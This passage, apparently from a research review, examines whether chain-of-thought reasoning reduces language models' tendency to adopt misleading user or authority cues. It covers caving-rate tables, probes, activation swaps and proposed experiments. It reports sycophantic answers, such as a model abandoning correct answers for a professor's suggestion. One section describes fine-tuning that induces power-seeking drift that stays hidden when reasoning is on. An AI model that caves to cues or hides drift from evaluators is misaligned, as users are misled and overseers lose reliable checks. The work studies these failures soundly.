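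*Catching rationalization in the act* is closer to the question because it mainly studied misleading hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes on activations from before any reasoning to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and two instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, using only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, even though the probes were more flexible than linear ones. Whether a model would switch was therefore partly predictable before it reasoned, but less so than the answers to most of the uncued yes-or-no questions.

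This may mean that the hint and the model's own answer often still compete during the reasoning. The prediction may also be harder, since it concerns whether the hint would change an answer and not just what the answer would be. Probes could recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, they could also recover it almost perfectly at the start, but hardly at all in the middle. The success at the start proves little, because the hint is in the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not steer the models, so it is unknown whether changing that early state would have changed which answers switched to the hinted option.

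## The same weights with and without reasoning

Running the same model with and without reasoning holds its training fixed. Liu and Sreedhar did this with Qwen-3-8B to compare internal states. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared answers to questions with misleading cues. They also tracked the model's preferred answer from the end of the prompt to the end of its reasoning.

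### Caving with and without a chain of thought

Feng and colleagues used about 3,100 questions with a correct answer, taken from exams, mathematics and a set of common misconceptions. They used a similar number of questions without a correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague who works on a personal project during office hours. The cue was either a user's remark ("I think the answer is B, but I'm curious what you think") or a statement that a Stanford professor thought B might be true. The cued option was never the correct answer or the one the model gave without the cue. One version of each prompt asked for the answer alone, and the other asked the model to think step by step first.

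The caving rates, which cover only the questions that each model answered correctly without the cue, were as follows:

| Model | User's remark, direct | User's remark, after reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
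| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced caving in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which caved more often with both cues. The only reasoning model of the six, o3-mini, produces hidden reasoning before either kind of answer, so the instruction changed only its visible text.

A model that stops following the cue does not always return to its original answer. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, 37% of its answers under the professor cue matched neither the cued option nor the answer it gave without the cue, compared with 5% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign of independent reasoning. But reasoning can also introduce errors unrelated to the cue, so the drop in cued answers may be partly due to the model switching to other wrong answers.

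When a question has no correct answer, a changed answer still shows the cue's influence, though it is not an error. Reasoning gave less protection on these questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user's remark on 41 of 2,894 questions when it answered directly and on 649 after reasoning. GPT-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B also followed the remark more often after reasoning. A moral dilemma usually contains nothing that would refute the user's view, much as Tulu-3 had nothing to recalculate on knowledge questions.

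### What reasoning corrected and what it added

Feng and colleagues sorted the cued questions into four outcomes by comparing each model's direct and reasoned answers:

| Outcome | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sycophancy | Cued | Cued |
| Corrected | Cued | Uncued |
| Induced sycophancy | Uncued | Cued |
| Never sycophantic | Uncued | Uncued |

If we treat the direct answer as the initial disposition, their counts give all the quantities in the formula from the first section. For the professor cue on questions with a correct answer, they are:

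| Model | Lured starts (p) | Corrected (c) | Corrupted (h) | Final lure rate (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| o3-mini | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

These values are rough because the four outcomes cover only a third of the questions for some models and about 70% for others. They still help explain the exception. Reasoning lowers the lure rate only if it corrects more answers than it corrupts:

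pc > (1 − p)h

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave the cued answer without reasoning, so reasoning had more opportunity to add cued answers than to remove them. It added 194 and removed 64. Reasoning switched GPT-3.5 from other answers to the cued one at nearly the same rate, but GPT-3.5 gave the cued answer far more often without reasoning, so reasoning removed 290 cued answers and added only 29. Reasoning can therefore make a model that rarely follows a cue follow it more often, unless its reasoning is as reliable as o3-mini's.

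### The effect of being asked to reason

These values of c attribute every correction to the written reasoning, but the two prompts differ before the model writes anything. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of that difference in the three open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They placed the words "Therefore, the best answer is (" directly after the prompt, so that an option letter had to come next, and compared the scores of two letters:

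ΔL = logit(uncued answer) − logit(cued answer)

A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. ΔL is positive when the model favours the answer it gives without the cue, and negative when it favours the cued answer. The researchers measured ΔL in every layer with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

On prompts without a cue, ΔL stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then rose steeply. With either cue, the final layer favoured the cued answer. But ΔL was consistently higher when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, even though the model had not yet written any. The instruction raised ΔL more on questions with a correct answer than on subjective ones, and more with the professor cue than with the user's remark.

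An instruction to reason can thus weaken the cued answer before the model writes any reasoning. Some of the corrections in the table may have happened by the end of the prompt, in which case c overstates the effect of the written reasoning.

The instruction may not be the whole cause, because the direct prompt also forbids any explanation, which could make a model more compliant in general and so more likely to follow the cue. Forcing a letter immediately after asking for reasoning is also unusual, and could make the model less sure of every option. A negative ΔL would then move towards zero without the uncued answer becoming any more attractive.

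### How the preference moves during the reasoning

Feng and colleagues then divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts. They cut it off after each part, added the same closing words and measured ΔL again. On average, the preference for the cued answer grew stronger in the persistent cases. In the corrected cases, the models first favoured the cued answer and then moved towards the uncued one, while in the induced cases they moved the other way. In the cases that were never sycophantic, the preference for the uncued answer stayed stable.

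Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt. They grouped the cases by final answer, which guarantees part of the pattern they found, because a corrected case has to end on the uncued answer whatever happens in between. An average can also look gradual even when each answer switches suddenly, if the switches happen at different points.

The start of the corrected curve is more informative because these cases began on the cued side even though the prompt had already asked for reasoning. The instruction alone had not been enough to correct them. This is direct evidence that written reasoning can override a wrong answer that a misleading cue has made attractive. The evidence comes from instruct models, so it shows that such a correction is possible, but not that reasoning training works by making it more common.

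### Corrections that do not mention the cue

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each corrected chain of thought discussed the cue and, if not, whether it analysed the cued option more closely than the model's reasoning did without the cue. Most often the chain did neither and seemed to ignore the cue. Chains openly disagreed with the professor more often than with the user.

A model can therefore correct for a misleading cue by working through the question as if the cue were absent. On the boxer question, it could compare 995 with 5 and answer "technician" without mentioning the stereotype. Counting only explicit rejections of the cue would miss such corrections.

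When the models followed the cue on questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw was a conclusion that did not follow from the reasoning, and calculation errors were less common. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B incorrectly worked through an algebra problem whose answer was 12 and arrived at 2, which was not among the options. It then gave 12.5, the answer the user had suggested. On subjective questions, the reasoning typically listed only the advantages of the cued option.

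### When the pull comes from the model's own answer

Reasoning can also help a model abandon an answer it has already given. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with conversations about invented objects, so that a model could not answer from memory. In each conversation, they gave the model general rules, such as "red objects are usually cubic", and asked whether a particular object had some property. They then added facts one at a time and repeated the question.

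Suppose the model has just answered "yes". The next fact may support that answer or defeat it, for instance by making the object an exception to a rule. A model with confirmation bias handles supporting facts better than defeating ones. Sadhu and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy, and tested Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and on:

| Qwen3-32B | Accuracy on supporting facts | Accuracy on defeating facts | Gap |
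|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67.0 points |
| Thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8 points |

Thinking almost eliminated the gap. About a seventh of the reduction came from the model doing worse on supporting facts, and the rest came from it revising its answers better. In a second type of problem, about properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories, thinking reduced the gap from 29.5 to 6.5 points.

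With thinking off, the model labelled 80% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet revised its answer correctly on only 31%. It gave these labels after answering the main question. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label first, it was right only 41% of the time, so the 80% probably overstates how often the model had identified a fact's effect before answering.

GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, still had a 67-point gap on the rule-based problems, but almost none on the hierarchies. Reasoning before answering therefore does not always remove the bias. These results apply only indirectly to misleading cues, because the bias came from the model's earlier answer and the new facts were genuine evidence.

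### Fine-tuning that mostly changes direct answers

The studies so far held the weights fixed and varied only the reasoning, but Kaplan (2026) varied both the reasoning and the weights in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. "Disposition drift" here means a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task requires. "Disposition" is therefore used more broadly than to mean a leaning towards one answer.

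Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The training examples contained no reasoning. He then asked the model unrelated questions about expanding its own resources, access or influence, and counted how often it declined. The drift figures below are changes in that rate, in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The last column shows how far the model's activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100%:

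| Harmful share of training answers | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a harmful share of 75%, testing the model only with reasoning on would have revealed almost no problems, but the same weights gave much worse answers with reasoning off. After training on the medical answers, the model likewise gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions when it answered directly and on 2% when it reasoned.

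The internal readings rose along with the drift in direct answers. But Kaplan took them with reasoning switched off, so they do not show whether the model was in the same state when it was about to reason. The readings were also not specific to harm. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and harmful content then added a further shift only about half as large.

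The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, and misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. The model usually reached a good answer without visibly considering and rejecting a bad one, much as in the corrected cases of Feng and colleagues.

### What a row of dots can do

Very little reasoning was enough. In a separate run with the 75% model, Kaplan limited the reasoning to 256 tokens, which usually cut it off before it was finished, and also tried replacing it with filler of the same length:

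| Before the answer | Drift |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −22.9 |
| Repeated dots | −14.9 |
| A repeated sentence about thinking carefully | −14.7 |
| The model's own reasoning | −4.7 |

Filler dots seemed to remove nearly half as much drift as real reasoning did, even though dots cannot correct an argument. The evidence for this is weak, because across the two fillers and two models, filler differed reliably from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons. It is clearer that the model's own reasoning removed more drift than filler did.

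Kaplan proposes that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Any text where reasoning normally goes, even dots, might then partly restore its reasoning behaviour. The content of the reasoning could also bring back what the model learned in its original safety training, which would explain why real reasoning works better. Some of the effect is a ceiling effect, because reasoning pushed every version of the model towards the top of the scale, but this cannot account for a drift of 30 points.

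None of these tests used a misleading cue, but they suggest that training can change a model's direct answers while barely changing the answers it gives after reasoning. The reverse may also be possible. Because most examples in reasoning training contain a chain of thought, the training might change how a model behaves when it is about to reason but have little effect on its direct answers.

### A mode set by the prompt

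R1-Distill-Llama-8B has distinct internal states for reasoning and answering. Its activations shift abruptly at the special marker that separates its chain of thought from its answer. From about layer 5 of 32 onwards, a single direction separates the tokens before the marker from those after it. This direction stays much the same after correcting for the words in each part, so the difference does not simply reflect vocabulary. The direction also changes little when the answers follow an empty reasoning block, so a few characters of formatting seem to be enough to put the model into its answering state. No single direction or attention head has been shown to reliably switch the model between the two states, although steering several layers at once can shift the style of the text.

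A change at the start of the output can also make an instruct model reason. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that differed between prompts asking for a direct answer and prompts asking for reasoning. They then activated one or a few of these features at the first generated token only, without changing any weights. On school-level word problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 24.5% to 73.3% with a prompt that asked for a direct answer, compared with 79.3% for a prompt that asked for reasoning. The intervention did not improve accuracy on graduate-level science questions. They did not test misleading cues, but their results show that accuracy on some tasks can depend heavily on whether a model is set to reason when it begins its output.

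This affects how to interpret a difference at the last prompt token. Instruct and reasoning models usually receive differently formatted prompts, so a comparison between them changes both the weights and the format. Let m(w, f) be how strongly a model with weights w favours the lure when the prompt has format f. The instruct model has weights w₀ and the direct format f₀, and the reasoning model has weights w₁ and the reasoning format f₁. The difference between them then has two parts:

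m(w₁, f₁) − m(w₀, f₀) = training effect + format effect

training effect = m(w₁, f₀) − m(w₀, f₀)

format effect = m(w₁, f₁) − m(w₁, f₀)

Suppose the instruct model favours "boxer" over "technician" by 2 units, and the reasoning model favours "technician" by 1 when it is about to reason. The preference has reversed, for a total change of −3. If the reasoning model still favours "boxer" by 1.5 when it has to answer directly, training accounts for only −0.5 of that change, and the format accounts for the other −2.5. These numbers are invented, but Feng and colleagues found a format effect on cued answers in three instruct models whose weights never changed.

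Training can itself produce a format effect. Reasoning training might flip a model's initial disposition from "boxer" to "technician" whenever the prompt indicates that it will reason, but leave its direct answers unchanged. A user who switched reasoning off would then get "boxer" again and might wrongly conclude that the written reasoning had been correcting the answer.

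## Measurements that would separate the two accounts

No study discussed so far gave a model the same misleading cues before and after reasoning training, compared its answers with and without reasoning, and also altered its internal states to see which ones affected the answers. Dhoot and colleagues came closest with OLMo-3-32B, but they studied its answers and chains of thought, not its internal states. A sequence of tests could fill this gap, starting with those that need only the model's answers.

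One invented example can illustrate all of these measurements. It has 100 questions like the boxer one, each with a correct option and a lure. The parent is the checkpoint before reasoning training, and the child is the reasoning model trained directly from it. Without the cue, both models answer all 100 questions correctly, even when they answer immediately. With the cue, the parent gives the lure on 40 questions when it answers immediately, and the child gives it on 20 after reasoning.

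### Forcing an answer before and after reasoning

The pair must consist of a reasoning model and the model it was trained from, unlike the two Llama models that Liu and Sreedhar compared. It would also help to train a third model from the same starting model on the same questions, but with direct answers in place of reasoning. If the third model resisted the cue as well as the reasoning model does, extra training on the questions would explain the improvement, rather than the reasoning text.

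The experimenter can force an immediate answer by closing the reasoning block before any reasoning begins, as Dang and colleagues did. Adding an opening such as "The answer is (" then lets the experimenter read the probability of each option, as Boppana and colleagues did partway through the reasoning. These probabilities can show changes that leave the top answer the same. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of questions, which a count of changed answers would miss.

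If the child's immediate answers contain 20 lures, training has changed the first response and reasoning has added nothing. If they contain 40, the whole drop from 40 to 20 comes from reasoning. If they contain 30, training removed ten lures before any reasoning, and reasoning removed ten more.

Even if a model initially favours the lure equally often before and after reasoning training, it may do so on different questions. It might favour the lure on 40 of 100 questions both times, but if training had redistributed those leanings at random, the two sets would share only about 16 questions. Under the correction account, the initial disposition survives, so the sets should mostly overlap. This needs checking because supervised reasoning training did change which questions OLMo-3 initially yielded on.

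Forcing the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning would show when a correction happens. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, using Qwen3 models and questions without misleading cues. On multiple-choice questions, the models briefly left an answer and returned to it about three times per chain. The researchers therefore counted a switch only if the new answer held for several sentences in a row, and about half of the multiple-choice questions then showed no switch. The same rule would keep brief changes from counting as corrections. It would also miss a real correction in the last sentence or two, so the experimenter should compare the result with the model's final answer.

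### Why a forced answer can mislead

Reasoning models may have little practice at answering immediately. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) forced seven of them to answer questions from five benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 53.4% with no reasoning and 76.9% with full reasoning. Many of the questions presumably require reasoning, but the method of forcing answers may also have lowered accuracy. When a separate model read the unfinished reasoning and answered instead, its accuracy was 4.1 points higher than that of the forced answers at a budget of 1,500 tokens. For the five reasoning models with a stricter forcing method, the difference was 2.9 points.

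A few characters of formatting can hide an ability that a model still has. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), no 9-billion-parameter model opened a reasoning block by itself after instruction tuning, and accuracy fell to between 22.4% and 33.5%. When the researchers opened the block for them, the models that had not been trained on repeated solutions kept their earlier accuracy. A model that gives the answer suggested by a misleading cue when forced to answer might likewise do so only because the format is unfamiliar.

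Forcing may narrow what Yao and colleagues call the gap and make the child look more susceptible than it is, so the uncued questions serve as one control. It would be fairest to compare the models on questions where both favour the correct option by a similar margin. Running both models in both prompt formats would separate the effect of training from the effect of format. The experimenter could also fill the reasoning block with a plain restatement of the question, so that the child answers in its usual format without having worked anything out. Kaplan's results with rows of dots suggest that even filler may have some effect, so trying several kinds would be wise.

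A model may still reason in its answer when its thinking mode is disabled. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out explicit inferences in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with thinking disabled. In the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, strict instructions to give only the answer lowered accuracy by about 15 points on open-ended questions, but accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The test should therefore offer fixed options and supply the beginning of the model's answer.

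It also helps to confirm that forced answers show the same weakness as ordinary ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) confirmed this in four models by switching their thinking on and off. In both modes, the models treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones. The weakness was present before the models reasoned, and reasoning did not correct it.

### Reading the lure at each layer

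The next step is to track the lure across layers at two positions, the cue and the last prompt token. The model's state at the cue reflects only the text up to that point. If the cue comes before the question, that state can represent the cue but cannot yet favor an answer, so the cue should come last where the wording allows.

If a probe detects the lure at the cue in both models, but the final layers at the last prompt token favour it only in the parent, then the child has encoded the lure but overridden it before generating any text, which is a flip. If the lure leads the correct answer by the same margin in both models at that token, there is no flip.

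A probe's accuracy cannot separate the two accounts on its own, because a model may represent a lure in order to reject it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has and its base model lacks. They found one that activates when the user states something false. A probe could detect such a feature perfectly even when the model is about to correct the user.

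The probe should be trained and tested only on cued questions, labelled by whether the model's forced answer was the lure. Since every question then contains a cue, the probe can't predict the label just by detecting one. Testing it on a kind of cue absent from its training data would be a further check.

Failing to read a signal from a model also doesn't prove that the signal is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that change a model's behaviour even though the logit lens cannot decode them.

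### Probes that detected something else

Huang and colleagues met this problem while building *CogBias*. They compared prompts containing a bias trigger with control prompts, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The controls also contained an instruction to think carefully and rely on facts. Probes distinguished the two sets with more than 99% accuracy, even in the earliest layer, and did equally well on all 30 types of judgement bias. Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes had detected the instruction.

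They then matched the prompts so that both versions gave guidance of the same length about the same mental shortcut, but one described the shortcut as usually reliable and the other warned that it can cause errors. The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy. They take this as evidence that the models represent the bias itself, but it doesn't establish that, because a probe could be detecting only whether the guidance endorses the shortcut or warns against it. Accuracy also remains high in the earliest layers, which they themselves treat as a warning sign. On judgement biases the probes averaged 99.8% across 80 layers, so no layer can have scored below about 85%.

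*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* found a similar confound in Qwen3-14B. The researchers took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it might only have detected which benchmark the problem came from. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

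That fall was nearly inevitable because type and benchmark coincide, so removing one removes the other. The researchers accept that they may have discarded real signal. The experiment shows that this kind of design can't separate format from reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the model represents only format.

For misleading cues, the remedy is to change the right answer without changing the format, as in the earlier example of the boxer question with its numbers swapped. A probe that gives the same reading for both versions has detected the stereotype rather than the error.

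### Swapping the prompt state between checkpoints

Activation patching can also be done between two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines this version as giving both models the same input and replacing activations in one with those from the other. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this one layer at a time between a base model and its tuned version. Here, the experimenter would replace the child's state at the last prompt token with the parent's, then let the child reason as usual.

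If the flip account is right, the child loses its advantage and gives 40 lures, but if the correction account is right, it still gives 20, because it would have started from the same leaning anyway.

However, the last prompt token is usually part of the chat template, and it may carry much more than a leaning. Minder and colleagues gave a hybrid model the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This recovered at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the more chat-specific half of the features they had found. Swapping the whole state could therefore change whether the child reasons at all. It would be safer to transfer only the effect of the cue:

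h′ = h_child(uncued) + [h_parent(cued) − h_parent(uncued)]

The subtraction removes whatever the parent's state contains both with and without the cue, including its general mode. The child can also attend to the cue while it generates text, so the experimenter should repeat the swap at every prompt position to find out whether the last token carries the whole effect.

The two models' layers may also fit together badly. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this by joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Write U for the state that the lower layers produce and L for the upper layers, each from the base model (B) or its descendant (D). Y is the lead of the descendant's preferred next token over the base model's. Then

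C = [Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)] − [Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of installing the descendant's upper layers above its own lower layers, and the second is the effect of installing them above the base model's. If C is zero, the upper layers have the same effect in both places. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, C was +1.39 logits, so its upper layers depend on the lower layers trained with them. For Tulu-3, C grew from +0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to +2.20 in the final model. For OpenMath2, a mathematics model from the same Llama base, C was −0.54.

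Mismatched coordinates are probably not the cause. In five pairs of base and instruct models, Zhou rotated one model's activations to fit the other's, and the average C barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. But if a parent's state has little effect in the child, the reason may be that the child's upper layers do not respond to it. Measuring Y, the lure's lead over the correct answer, for all four combinations of state and upper layers would show whether this is the case. Zhou measured C at the first token on which two models disagreed and did not use misleading cues, so the size of C for lures is unknown.

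A swap confined to the probe's direction could miss the part of the state that affects the answer. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), moving a readable feature from a fine-tuned model into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while moving a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%.

In another swap, the experimenter replaces the child's state on the cued prompt with its own state on the uncued version, leaving the written prompt unchanged. If the initial disposition has no influence, the child will still give the lure as its final answer about 20 times. If those answers came from an initial disposition toward the lure, most of them should disappear.

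### Swapping the reasoning text

The complementary test keeps the prompt state fixed and changes only the reasoning text. The parent reads the cued question, is given the child's reasoning in place of its own, and then answers. Macar and colleagues moved reasoning between hinted and unhinted prompts in this way, but within one model. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) passes reasoning from one model to another and warns that misleading reasoning can also spread this way.

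If the correction account is right, the text reduces the lures, so the parent's lures should fall from 40 to about 20. If they stay near 40, the text is not responsible for the reduction.

A fall to 20 would not refute the flip account, because a child that leaned towards "technician" from the start would also write reasoning that supports "technician", and the parent would probably follow it. Cutting the text just before the first mention of an answer would reduce this problem but not remove it.

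Models sometimes resist text they did not write, which could make an effective correction look weak. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted reasoning that argued against a model's usual preference, and Claude Opus 4.5 departed from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. Every model they tested resisted more when the text opposed its preference than when it agreed. As controls, the parent should therefore also receive its own reasoning copied back, and child-written reasoning that agrees with its leaning.

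### Calibrating the steering strength

Steering can test the same link in graded steps, but the same steering strength may affect different models by different amounts, as noted for R1-Distill. In *CogBias*, the strength that worked best against response biases, such as a preference for the first option, was 1.6 in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) searched for the strongest push that still left the text coherent. This equalises the damage to each model but not the effect on its answers. Matching the effect on immediate answers, as suggested earlier, suits this question better. The experimenter would choose a strength for each model that raises the lure's log-odds by the same amount on a separate set of items, then apply the push only while the model reads the prompt. If the child's immediate answers change but its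 answers after reasoning do not, the reasoning has cancelled the push or never depended on it. If no strength changes even the immediate answers, the direction is wrong and the test is uninformative.

Random directions of the same length are an essential control. Huang and colleagues found that pushes in random directions also reduced bias, and that their learned directions did only 1.6% better.

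### What crosscoders could add

Probes find only what the experimenter thought to look for. A crosscoder can turn up features that nobody had in mind, and it gives each one a separate vector in each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the lengths of the two vectors. For a parent and child, the measure is

R = ‖d_parent‖ / (‖d_parent‖ + ‖d_child‖)

An R near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, an R near 1 means that only the parent does, and an R near 0 means that only the child does. If a feature that promotes the lure had an R near 1, training might have removed it, as in a flip. If its R were near 0.5 and another feature became active only when the reasoning reached the numbers, that would look more like correction.

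Standard crosscoders can get R wrong because their training penalises long vectors. This penalty can shrink a feature's vector to zero in one model even though that model still uses the feature. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 features labelled as unique to the chat model were not. A version that keeps only the most active features largely avoided the error. Adding the more chat-specific half of its features to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

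Even the better version of the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This matters because the backtracking signal that Ward and colleagues studied was an old direction with a new use. A crosscoder can suggest which features to swap, but finding out what those features do still requires swapping them.

The crosscoder's training text should include questions with misleading cues. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B with a distilled DeepSeek model using general web pages and chats, which probably contain few such questions. The child's training data can also confound the comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that models tuned on one topic carry signs of it even when they read unrelated text. A child trained only on mathematics might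 therefore differ from its parent mainly in carrying signs of mathematics.

### What each account predicts

With the values of p, c and h used in the first section, the 100 cued questions should give these results. All rows except the second count lures:

| Test | Flip | Correction | Readable, no influence | Stronger pull, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child answers immediately | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
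| Lure's lead at the last prompt token, compared with parent | Smaller | Same | Same | Larger |
| Child answers after reasoning | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Child reasons from the parent's state | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Child reasons from its own uncued state | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Parent answers after the child's reasoning | 20 to 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 16 are the lured starts that remain after the child's reasoning corrects 60% of the original 40. The zeros assume that reasoning adds no new lures, but it might, since the cue is still in the prompt.

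The flip account fails if the child, with the forcing controls in place, still gives about 40 lure answers immediately, mostly on the same questions as the parent. The correction account fails if the child immediately gives only 20, because the reasoning would then have nothing left to correct. It also fails if the parent still gives about 40 lure answers when it is given the child's reasoning, provided that the parent accepts unfamiliar text in the control runs.

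If changing the model's first leaning also changes its final answers, that is enough to reject the idea that the leaning has no influence. The last possibility, that training strengthens the cue's pull but reasoning offsets it, requires the reasoning-trained model to give the misleading answer more often than its parent model when both answer immediately.

A hundred questions would be enough to distinguish a model that gives the lure answer 20% of the time from one that gives it 40% of the time, a gap of about three standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. They would not be enough to distinguish 40% from 50%, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors. With about 400 questions, that gap would be 2.8 standard errors. Distinguishing 16% from 20% with similar confidence would take more than 1,500 questions, although comparing the two models question by question should reduce that number.
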